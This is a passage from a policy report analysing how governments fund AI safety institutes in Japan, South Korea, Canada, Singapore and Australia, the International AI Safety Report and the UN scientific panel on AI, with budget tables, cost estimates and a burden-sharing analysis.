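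METI explains the economic reasoning in more detail in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), which argues that companies may hesitate to use AI agents and robots because Japan is not ready to deal with incidents whose causes are hard to trace. METI expects guides, testing tools and eventually a certification scheme to make companies more confident, and so to increase private investment in AI. The argument is plausible, especially for hospitals and factories, where one accident could do a lot of damage. But METI's targets measure what the institute produces, such as three datasets, and one guide and one tool for the latest AI systems, so the institute could meet all of them without any increase in private investment.

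Trade is another motive. Tsuruoka, a METI official, warned at an AI safety symposium in October 2025 that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own (Tsuruoka, 2025, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*). The deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. International standards that suit Japanese robots and software could help exporters, and the benefit would go mainly to Japan.

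The institute also helps Japan deal with foreign developers. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to share evaluation methods and develop tests. Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day of the signing, thanked the company for working with the institute and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. The ruling party's panel proposed that developers around the world ask the institute to test their frontier models before release, as several already do with AISI. The published terms of the Anthropic agreement do not promise such access.

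Korean officials have been just as direct about business. At the institute's opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator and would not hinder Korean companies expanding abroad. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and other bodies started work with the institute the same day, and Kim promised to share solutions that would stop safety rules from becoming obstacles. A domestic institute that knows how foreign evaluators test models could save time and money for a Korean exporter facing the EU AI Act.

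South Korea aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers under its AI plan for 2026 to 2028, the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). None of the plan's twelve strategic fields has safety in its name, although some safety work may fall under headings such as regulation or international initiatives. Japan's government plans to declare a similar goal of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

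In Japan, this ambition could create a conflict of interest. METI oversees the agency that houses the safety institute and also pays for Noetra's model. AIST is a partner of the institute, does some of the institute's research on robot safety and helps Noetra build the model, which will control robots. If the institute ever tests that model, people at METI and AIST will have reasons to want it to do well. The ruling party's panel proposed that the Cabinet Office share control of the institute, mainly to secure money and staff, but this would also give the institute a supervisor with less at stake in Noetra's success.

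## Canada and Singapore: institutes built on research grants and universities

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. In June 2026 it promised another C$50 million without saying over how many years. Singapore's figure of S$10 million a year is less reliable because it averages a grant to a whole university research centre that is older than the safety institute. Australia opened its institute in 2026 with about A$7.5 million a year.

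The table converts amounts to US dollars at assumed rates of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, 78 to the Singapore dollar and 66 to the Australian dollar.

| Country | Total | Average per year | In US dollars | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | $7 million | The institute, including its research grants |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years | S$10 million | $8 million | The university centre that contains the institute |
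| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million | $5 million | The institute |

### How Canada divides the money

Canada's institute had a budget of C$50 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, gives the same amount. The 2024 budget included a C$2.4 billion package for AI, mostly for computing, and the institute's budget was about 2% of that package.

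The institute consists of an office in the ministry and two programmes that other organisations run. The office sets the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation based in Toronto, awards grants to Canadian and foreign researchers. The National Research Council, a federal research body, carries out projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity.

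The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records an agreement to pay CIFAR C$27 million between November 2024 and March 2029. If the institute's five-year budget ends on the same date, C$23 million is left for the ministry's office and the National Research Council. The government does not seem to publish how they divide it or how many people work for the institute. Over five years, C$23 million is C$4.6 million a year, which would pay for 23 people at C$200,000 per post if none of it went on equipment or contractors, so the government side of the institute probably has fewer staff than that.

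CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, well below the C$6 million or so a year that an even pace would mean. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each, the radio station CKOM reported. The institute also promised C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, a British research fund run by AISI. That contribution is probably not part of the C$2.4 million, since including it would leave only C$400,000 for two larger projects that CIFAR launched in November. Either way, the institute probably spent less than C$10 million in its first full year and could spend more than that in later ones.

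The C$1 million for the Alignment Project should count as Canadian spending, even if AISI includes it in its own figure for grant funding.

### The second C$50 million

Canada's 2025 budget does not seem to have changed the institute's funding. The ministerial briefing lists the budget's AI measures, including C$925.6 million over five years for public computing infrastructure, and none is for the institute.

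The increase came in June 2026, when *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) promised C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute so that it could track new risks, do more technical research and evaluate AI models. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes the strategy as a five-year programme. If the institute's money covers the same five years and comes on top of its original budget, the institute will have about C$20 million a year until March 2029.

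The promise to expand the institute suggests new money, because the original budget already covered its existing work. But the amount, C$50 million, is the same as in 2024, and the government has not explicitly said that the two add up to C$100 million.

Canada's 2026 budget does little to settle this. The main new measures in its security chapter, *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026), concern defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, and the chapter mentions the safe use of AI only as work already under way. The government could still pay for the expansion through a smaller item or the ministry's own budget. Until it publishes a yearly figure, C$10 million is the safest estimate for 2026, and C$20 million is plausible for later years.

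The strategy's reasons for funding safety work are largely economic, much like METI's in Japan. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants to raise this to 60% by 2034. In a survey of 47 countries, Canada came 42nd for trust in AI. The government expects people to use AI more once they know which systems are safe. Foreign users would also benefit from the institute's evaluations, but most of the extra business investment would be in Canada.

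### What Singapore's S$10 million covers

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical research for Singapore's institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, sets policy, represents the institute abroad and helps with the technical work.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page puts the Digital Trust Centre's funding at S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, starting in October 2022. The Centre's own *About Us* page confirms the sum. Neither page gives the length of the grant, but The Edge Markets' *Singapore to invest S$50 mil over next five years* (July 2021) appears to describe the same money, since the amount and both funders match. Over five years, that averages S$10 million a year, though no official source seems to describe this as the institute's budget.

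The grant is also older than any AI safety institute. When IMDA chose the university in June 2022 to host the Centre, the planned subjects were data sharing, digital identity and algorithms for judging whether a system can be trusted, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. Only the last is close to AI safety testing. The Centre also works with companies on products, gives businesses a place to try out data-sharing technology and aims to train 100 researchers. That target covers the whole field of digital trust, so it is not a count of AI safety staff. The institute does not seem to publish a headcount.

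The grant therefore contributes at most S$10 million a year to AI safety. The annual figure would be S$2 million if a fifth of the Centre's work concerned AI safety, and S$5 million if half did.

Singapore's total spending could be higher than the grant, because IMDA also does relevant work. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes AI Verify, a government framework and set of software tools for testing AI systems. IMDA probably pays for AI Verify and its own policy staff from its general budget. Moonshot, a free testing tool that the safety institute uses in joint exercises with other countries, is harder to assign to either the institute or IMDA, because the institute presents it as its own but is partly IMDA.

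A five-year grant that began in October 2022 would run out in autumn 2027. A new grant specifically for AI safety would give Singapore a figure comparable with Canada's.

### Testing without early access

The Canadian and Singaporean institutes have done plenty of work on models that are already public, whereas AISI's best-known work depends on developers letting it examine models before release.

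Singapore specialises in testing AI models in different languages. A model can behave safely in English but not in another language, and a developer that tests mainly in English may never notice. Singapore and Britain have led joint tests in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore also worked with Japan on translating safety tests.

Singapore and Canada jointly studied whether AI judges, language models that grade another model's answers, are consistent across languages. Evaluators often use them because people cannot read thousands of answers. If a judge is more lenient in Telugu than in English, a model could look safer in Telugu just because of the grading. The research is useful to every institute that tests in more than one language and requires no secret access.

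Both institutes also study AI agents. Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak confidential data during routine tasks. The National Research Council's 13 projects include work on the risks of autonomous agents, detecting deepfakes and making robots safe. Canada and Australia jointly lead the international network's research on AI-generated content and published an agenda for it in July 2025.

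CIFAR's grants pay for more basic research. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads one of the first ten projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others are trying to stop models from memorising private information in their training data, or to align AI systems with human values. If one of these methods works, developers anywhere could use it in models the Canadian institute never sees.

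An institute that tests only public models may find a dangerous fault when criminals are already using it. But it can download many capable models and examine them without asking permission. In AISI's cyber tests, recent downloadable models were only four to seven months behind closed ones, so an institute without early access could study such abilities after a similar delay. That is too late to stop a release but early enough to help governments and companies prepare for wider use.

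Canada may also gain some access through Cohere, a Canadian developer that has agreed to work with the institute on safety research and testing. In describing the agreement, the ministry does not say whether the institute can test Cohere's models before release.

### Australia's newer institute

Australia promised an institute at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 but did not fund one until its mid-year budget update in December 2025. Press reports differ on the amount. The Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) reports A$29.9 million over four years, while iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* gives almost A$30 million a year for four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

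The ABC's version is almost certainly right. A$29.9 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year, close to the later A$7.9 million. Under the other version, the institute's budget would have been cut by nearly three-quarters once it was established. CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025) also describes the institute as a A$29.9 million one.

The government gave the institute a broad remit for this money, covering "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and "downstream" harms to people who use AI or are affected by it. The government had decided against a single AI law and a central regulator, so existing agencies will rely on the institute for technical advice.

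The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned to be testing frontier models itself by 30 April, while it was still recruiting staff and buying computer systems. In July the assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, called the institute "a national testing capability" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*).

Weatherall wants the government to be more ambitious, and the member of parliament Kate Chaney has suggested spending A$100 million a year. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) argues that this would be minor in a federal budget of A$735 billion and could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. Australia could clearly afford it, at about 0.014% of the budget. It is less clear whether the institute could spend the money well, because its funding would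 increase roughly thirteenfold and it was still hiring its first staff a few months earlier.

### Why small states can look generous

A few million dollars can be a large contribution from a small economy. Suppose Singapore spends only S$2 million (about US$1.6 million) a year on its institute. The American economy is roughly fifty times as large, so the United States would have to spend about US$80 million a year to match that share of GDP, which is eight times what Congress allowed the US centre for 2026.

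Fixed costs explain part of this apparent generosity. Any institute needs a director, people to work with foreign governments and companies, secure computers, and enough engineers to run tests and understand the results. Canada's ministry has a dedicated office for the research agenda and international work, and a country half Canada's size would need a similar office. There seems to be no published estimate of the minimum cost of an institute, but 15 people at $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year.

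The table shows three imaginary states that each spend the $3 million minimum plus $2 for every $1 million of GDP. The last column gives each state's burden ratio, measured against GDP.

| GDP | Fixed cost | Further spending | Total | Total per $1 million of GDP | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | $8.00 | 3.4 |
| $2.5 trillion | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million | $3.20 | 1.4 |
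| $25 trillion | $3 million | $50 million | $53 million | $2.12 | 0.9 |

The smallest state's burden ratio is nearly four times that of the largest, although all three states spend at the same rate beyond the minimum. Fixed costs can therefore hide the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser predicted. Even if the smallest state were free-riding and spent nothing beyond the $3 million minimum, its ratio would be well above 1.

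Fixed costs also discourage many small states from opening an institute. A comparison limited to the network's ten members includes only the small states that chose to pay the minimum. Adding the states that pay nothing would make small states as a group look much less generous.

A state can avoid most of the minimum cost by paying into someone else's programme, as Canada did with its C$1 million for the Alignment Project and Norway does through the EU budget. Putting an institute inside a university or ministry also helps, because the host already has offices, administrators and computers. Some of the institute's costs then appear in the host's accounts, as in South Korea.

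Besides safety research, Canada and Singapore presumably want experts who can advise their own governments, tests in the languages their citizens speak and a say in the network's decisions. The Digital Trust Centre's stated aims include making Singapore a trusted hub for the digital economy, a benefit other countries would not share. If the two countries cared only about the total amount of safety research, they could send all their money to AISI and save the cost of running their own institutes.

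Fixed costs matter much less for Britain. A minimum of $3 million is under 4% of AISI's planned budget of about $80 million, but 30% of the American centre's $10 million. Subtracting that minimum from both budgets would make AISI's eleven times as large as the American centre's, up from eight.

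## Who pays for the International AI Safety Report

Britain's government is the only one known to have paid cash for the International AI Safety Report. DSIT has awarded contracts worth £920,000 (about $1.2 million) to produce it, and AISI supplies much of the secretariat. Other governments mainly contribute their experts' time. There seems to be no published total, but the second edition probably cost Britain between £1.1 million and £1.4 million.

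### Origin, editions and control

The report summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It dates from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where the governments present agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the project, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair*. Mila is the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded.

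The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, inspired the report, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. Each of the three main reports has come out in time for an international AI summit. Bengio's office has also issued two interim updates and announced the first in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

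| Publication | Date | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None |
| Second full report | February 2026 | India, February 2026 |

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Under these rules, the chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. An advisory panel nominated by the governments invited to Bletchley and by the UN, the EU and the OECD comments on drafts. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot block publication. The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel and coordinates edits in response to its comments.

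### What Britain has paid

The first contract was worth £200,000 and went to Mila, according to DSIT's procurement notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It covered both the interim report and the first full report. DSIT signed it on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report appeared, so either the contract paid for some work in arrears or the money for the early work came from somewhere else. If the money came from somewhere else, the first edition cost more than £200,000, even without counting the secretariat.

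The contract for the second edition was worth £720,000 and ran from June 2025 to March 2026. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) required Mila to find, employ and pay the technical specialists who wrote the report, as well as graphic designers, copyeditors, proofreaders and language reviewers. DSIT does not explain why the price more than tripled. One likely reason is that Mila's team produced more, since both Key Updates appeared during the contract.

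The secretariat is a separate cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat members from AISI and five from Mila. At an assumed £80,000 per post, including overheads, the nine AISI members would cost £720,000 for a year of full-time work, as much as the contract, or £360,000 if they spent half their time on the report. Adding the contract gives the range of £1.1 million to £1.4 million. The contract may also pay for the five people at Mila, but this is unclear from DSIT's description.

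| Part of the second edition | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Writers, design and editing | Britain, through the contract with Mila |
| Secretariat staff at AISI | Britain, through AISI |
| Secretariat staff at Mila | Unclear; possibly Britain, through the same contract |
| Bengio's time as chair | Unclear |
| Advisory panel members' time | Probably their employers, many of them governments |

Neither procurement notice mentions a fee for Bengio. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post that the Canadian government supports, so Canada may in effect be paying for some of his time.

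Britain probably pays for translation as well. The UK government published the executive summary of the 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, but does not seem to have given the cost. Translating a summary costs little compared with writing the report, so the missing figure hardly affects the estimate.

AISI's budget almost certainly covers the secretariat's salaries, and probably the contract with Mila too, because DSIT describes AISI as the body that needed the contractor. If so, neither is British spending on top of that budget. If the report cost £1.1 million to £1.4 million, it would account for about 2% of AISI's budget for 2025–26.

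The report also costs much less than the diplomacy around it. DSIT spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit, according to its *Response* (2024). That is 30 times the value of the two Mila contracts. France, South Korea and India paid for later summits where governments discussed the report, but those summits had many other purposes, so counting their costs as contributions to the report would be misleading.

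### What others give in kind

About half of the people on the advisory panel in July 2025 were officials of governments or international bodies. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, Canada its chief science adviser and Singapore an executive from IMDA. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists Liming Zhu, a research director at the state research agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative on the second edition. They presumably did the work as part of their normal jobs. They also agreed to promote the findings in their own countries, which saves Britain some of the cost of publicising them.

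Bengio and colleagues also thank 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and roughly 70 informal reviewers for reading drafts, as well as 24 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. The OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute supplied new research for the chapter on how AI might develop by 2030.

Nobody seems to have put a value on this help, but it can be estimated roughly. If 30 panel members each spent five days on the report, and 140 reviewers and advisers each spent two, the total would be 430 days of work, worth £215,000 at £500 a day. Even twice that amount would be well below the British contribution, and it would be spread over many countries and employers. A government whose official spent five days on the panel would have contributed £2,500.

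The writers' employers may be making the larger hidden contribution. The second edition has 33 named writers below the chair. If all £720,000 had gone to them, they would have received an average of less than £22,000 each, and the contract also had to cover design and editing. So either most writers worked on the report for only a few weeks or months, or universities and think tanks paid part of their salaries while they wrote it. Many of these employers are American, including Stanford, MIT and the Carnegie Endowment.

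### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States was among the countries that gave the first report its mandate. It did not back the second, as Bengio confirmed.

In July 2025, the UK government's list of the panel's members, titled *International AI Safety Report*, still included an American nominee, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The list in the 2026 edition has the same 29 other countries and three international bodies, but not the United States. The date of the American departure is uncertain because Britain may have been slow to update the earlier list.

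The reason is also unclear. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, although a senior State Department official said in June 2026 that it was still talking to allies about coordination, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But the International AI Safety Report is not a framework, and its rules forbid policy recommendations. The administration may have disliked the report's contents or wanted to avoid anything that looked like international governance.

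The decision had no visible effect on the report's funding. There is no sign that the US government ever paid for the report, so Britain had no American contribution to replace. The effect on the writing was also small. The report lost one official's comments, but nine of the 33 writers were at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts.

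The report may have lost more in authority than in funding. A joint assessment is meant to give governments an agreed set of facts before they negotiate, and the United States, which has the most leading AI developers, no longer endorses this one. Bengio said that a wider consensus would have been better. American officials can still read the report for free.

### Closer to a pure public good than testing

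The Crown owns the report, but under the Open Government Licence anyone can copy and reuse the text as long as they credit the source. Britain therefore could not have punished the United States for leaving by withholding the second edition. This makes the report a better example of a public good than most of the tests an institute runs.

The report also contains little that a government would want to hide, because it summarises existing research. By contrast, the UK government has said that findings from AISI's tests inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and much of that exchange is private. The report's rules allow for confidential or classified material, but the finished report is public.

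Countries without an institute probably gain the most from the report. AISI's staff already know much of what it contains, and in some areas they produced the evidence. An official in Rwanda or Chile may have no colleagues who can test a frontier model, and without the report would depend on what companies choose to publish. Language limits this benefit, because the 2026 edition is more than 150 pages long and in English.

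Unlike contributions in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, contributions to the report don't simply add up. A second country's review of the same research would mostly duplicate the first. Extra money could buy more translations or more frequent updates, but once one government has paid for a competent report, the others have very little reason to pay for another. The cost is also so low that any member of the institutes' network could afford it alone.

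But the sponsor has to keep paying, because the report's findings soon go out of date. The 2026 edition reports that AI agents can reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If a government paid for one edition and then stopped, the world would have reliable information for only a year or so.

### What Britain gets for its money

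Britain's most obvious private benefit is prestige. In January 2025 the government promoted the first full report as "the global handbook on AI safety", and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used the launch to present Britain as a leader in international agreement on AI safety. The 2026 edition has a foreword by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, who mentions AISI and Britain's commitment to international partnerships. India's technology minister also has a foreword, because India was hosting the next summit, so a government could get that kind of publicity without paying for the report.

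The sponsor also has some influence over the work itself. Bengio is a direct ministerial appointment, and the British secretary of state agreed to extend his term by 12 months for the second edition. The secretariat, which includes AISI staff, advises him on whom to recruit and how to make the report useful to policymakers. British officials therefore see drafts early and hear every government's objections to them. They have less control over timing, since the report has to be ready for summits in other countries.

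The change of scope in 2026 is the best test of whether this influence matters. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. This brought the report closer to AISI's own priorities, a year after the institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Bengio says a narrower report is more useful where uncertainty is high, and complements the UN's scientific panel, which he also co-chairs, according to Mila. That explanation is convincing enough on its own. The Bletchley summit had also emphasised frontier risks from the start, and the 2026 edition still covers jobs and human autonomy, neither of which is central to AISI's work. British preferences may have helped, but nothing in the public record shows that they were decisive.

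Several arrangements protect the report from its sponsor's influence. The writers work for Mila, not DSIT, and DSIT cited their accountability to Bengio as a reason for choosing Mila without a competition. The panel includes governments with very different interests, among them China's, and its members could object publicly if Britain distorted the findings. The report is also barred from making policy recommendations, one of the main things a sponsor might want to control. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of that edition, though an assurance from the sponsor is weaker evidence of independence than the rules themselves.

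These protections depend heavily on Bengio. He decides what goes into the report, and the institute he founded gets the contract. This makes it hard for a British official to change a sentence, but it gives one scientist's judgement a great deal of weight. A minister who disliked the result could also decline to reappoint him or to fund another edition without breaking the rules on content.

### The search for a permanent home

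An international host could reduce both problems. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for a permanent host and considered the network of safety institutes a logical successor to Britain. It warned against having the UN lead both this report and a broader one of its own, because this report could then lose its speed, focus and independence.

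The network's ten members could easily share the annual cost of £1.4 million, since an equal split would come to £140,000 each. They would find it harder to agree on who appoints the chair, especially as the United States is a member but did not back the latest edition. The low cost may even have slowed the search for another funding arrangement, since Britain can keep paying without much strain and the other governments already get the report for free.

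By early December 2026 there was no sign of a new host. The second contract with Mila ended on 31 March, and DSIT does not seem to have published another or announced a third edition. If a third edition is to appear in early 2027, a year after the last, work on it should already be under way.

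## Who pays for the UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI does not seem to have a published budget, though it has an institutional home, which the International AI Safety Report still lacks. UN bodies lend the panel existing staff. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private American fund have also contributed money or in-kind help, but neither they nor the UN seem to have disclosed the amounts. A rough estimate puts the panel's cost at $2.3 million a year. If the UN split all of that among its members by its usual formula, the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members, would owe about $506,000.

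### Members, tasks and first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and set out its terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They may not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

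More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

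The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. The report covers a much wider range of topics than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, schools, culture and children's rights. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

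### The American vote against the panel

The United States did not force a vote on the resolution that created the panel. It could easily have done so, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a different text and was the only country to oppose that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later it did request a vote, this time on appointing the 40 members. The General Assembly voted 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions.

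The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate", Euronews (2026) reported. She wanted the UN to focus again on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies, and complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent, according to the Inquirer.

The first objection is weak as a criticism of the panel alone, because the panel cannot dictate anything, but it is stronger against the wider process. The same resolution set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. In 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs will try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. An earlier draft went further and mentioned a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts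 terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. A government that wants no international rules on AI therefore has some reason to resist the process early.

Despite American opposition to the panel, two of its members are from the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms.

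### Staff on loan

The General Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". So the UN's regular budget, which pays for its core staff and meetings, did not grow to cover the panel, and staff who work on the panel have less time for their other work.

This wording may also explain why there seems to be no cost estimate for the AI panel. When a resolution requires new spending, the Secretary-General normally gives the Assembly a statement of what it will cost. He did so for a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war, in *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*. The United Nations reported that the Assembly's budget committee then considered that panel together with four other disarmament items, at a combined cost of nearly $800,000 for 2025. The nuclear panel therefore needed less than that in new money for its first year,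 but the AI panel is almost twice as large.

The closest thing to a budget decision on the AI panel came before the panel existed and concerned the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates the panel's secretariat. In November 2024 Guterres requested ten new posts for the office, from a director to an administrative assistant, in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The Assembly's advisory committee on budgets recommended against all ten. It thought converting existing posts would be enough to start with and suggested reviewing the office's needs in the next budget. The budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

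The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists a secretariat of 21 people. Nine work for the UN's digital office, including two who handle fundraising and logistics, and three are editors from the United Nations University. The other nine are rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO, the human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

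If these 21 people spent half their time on the panel, at an assumed $200,000 per full-time post, they would cost $2.1 million a year. Bringing 40 members to one meeting at $5,000 each would add $200,000, for a total of $2.3 million. The true figure could easily be half or double this, since some of the rapporteurs may have helped for only a few weeks.

The panel's members are probably unpaid. They are legally UN "experts on mission", who must not take instructions from governments, but neither the resolution nor the preliminary report mentions a salary or fee. Their employers therefore seem to be donating the members' time, as with the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The members met online more than 60 times and once in person for three days. If each spent 20 days on the report, at the £500 a day assumed for that advisory panel, their time was worth about $530,000 in total.

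### Named donors, undisclosed amounts

The secretariat thanks four donors in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded with the fortune of eBay's founder. It writes that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Acknowledgements tend to exaggerate, but this one suggests that the panel could not have done its work with borrowed staff alone.

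Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, so some or all of its contribution may have been the venue and hospitality rather than cash. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the founding resolution, so Spain had more of its reputation at stake in the panel than most governments did.

The General Assembly wanted voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". The UN has published the donors' names, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that it has not disclosed the amounts, any conditions or the split between money and help in kind. They object that outsiders cannot check whether donors have bought influence, though they do not accuse them of doing so. They also find it awkward that three rich countries and a fund with roots in the technology industry support a panel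 that warns about the concentration of AI power.

Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. This would protect the panel's independence but would not reduce free-riding, because each government would still decide whether to contribute.

Private money also risks bringing big technology companies closer to the panel. The states that negotiated the resolution widely agreed on keeping these companies at a distance, though they disagreed about how much say governments should have over the panel, Oweke writes. Yet the resolution encourages the private sector to contribute, and in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres (2026) urged industry to support the panel's work. He may have meant data and expertise as well as money. No technology company is on the donor list so far.

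Britain, Canada, South Korea and China were also missing from the panel's list of donors as of July, although they had welcomed the panel. The first three spoke or joined statements in its favour in February, and China urged it to give priority to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Britain has, however, funded the International AI Safety Report.

Voluntary funding can keep a scientific panel going for a long time without making it secure. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, dates from 1988 and relies on a trust fund of voluntary contributions. In a fundraising paper, the panel was still working through three scenarios for contributions up to 2029 to safeguard the fund (IPCC, 2026).

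### The formula for compulsory contributions

The regular budget depends on assessed contributions, which every UN member must pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets out the current rates, which run from 2025 to 2027.

The calculation begins with each country's gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years and mostly converted at market exchange rates. Countries with heavy foreign debt get a deduction. Countries whose income per head is below the world average also get one, equal to 80% of the percentage gap. If a country's income per head is half the average, the gap is 50% and the formula excludes 40% of its income. The other members make up the difference.

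Finally, every country pays at least 0.001% of the budget and at most 22%, with a lower maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries. Only the United States pays the 22% maximum. Its economy is roughly a quarter of the world's, so its burden ratio is slightly below 1, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts a ratio above 1 for the largest member.

The table applies the rates to the estimated $2.3 million. These shares are notional, because states are not billed separately for the panel. UNESCO and the ITU have their own budgets, funded by separate contributions, so the formula covers only part of the secretariat's cost.

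| Payer | Assessed rate, 2025–27 | Notional share of the panel's cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $506,000 |
| China | 20.004% | $460,000 |
| Japan | 6.930% | $159,000 |
| Germany | 5.692% | $131,000 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $92,000 |
| Canada | 2.543% | $58,000 |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $54,000 |
| Spain | 1.895% | $44,000 |
| Singapore | 0.479% | $11,000 |
| All 27 EU members, including Germany and Spain | 22.219% | $511,000 |

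A country on the minimum rate, such as Tuvalu, would pay $23.

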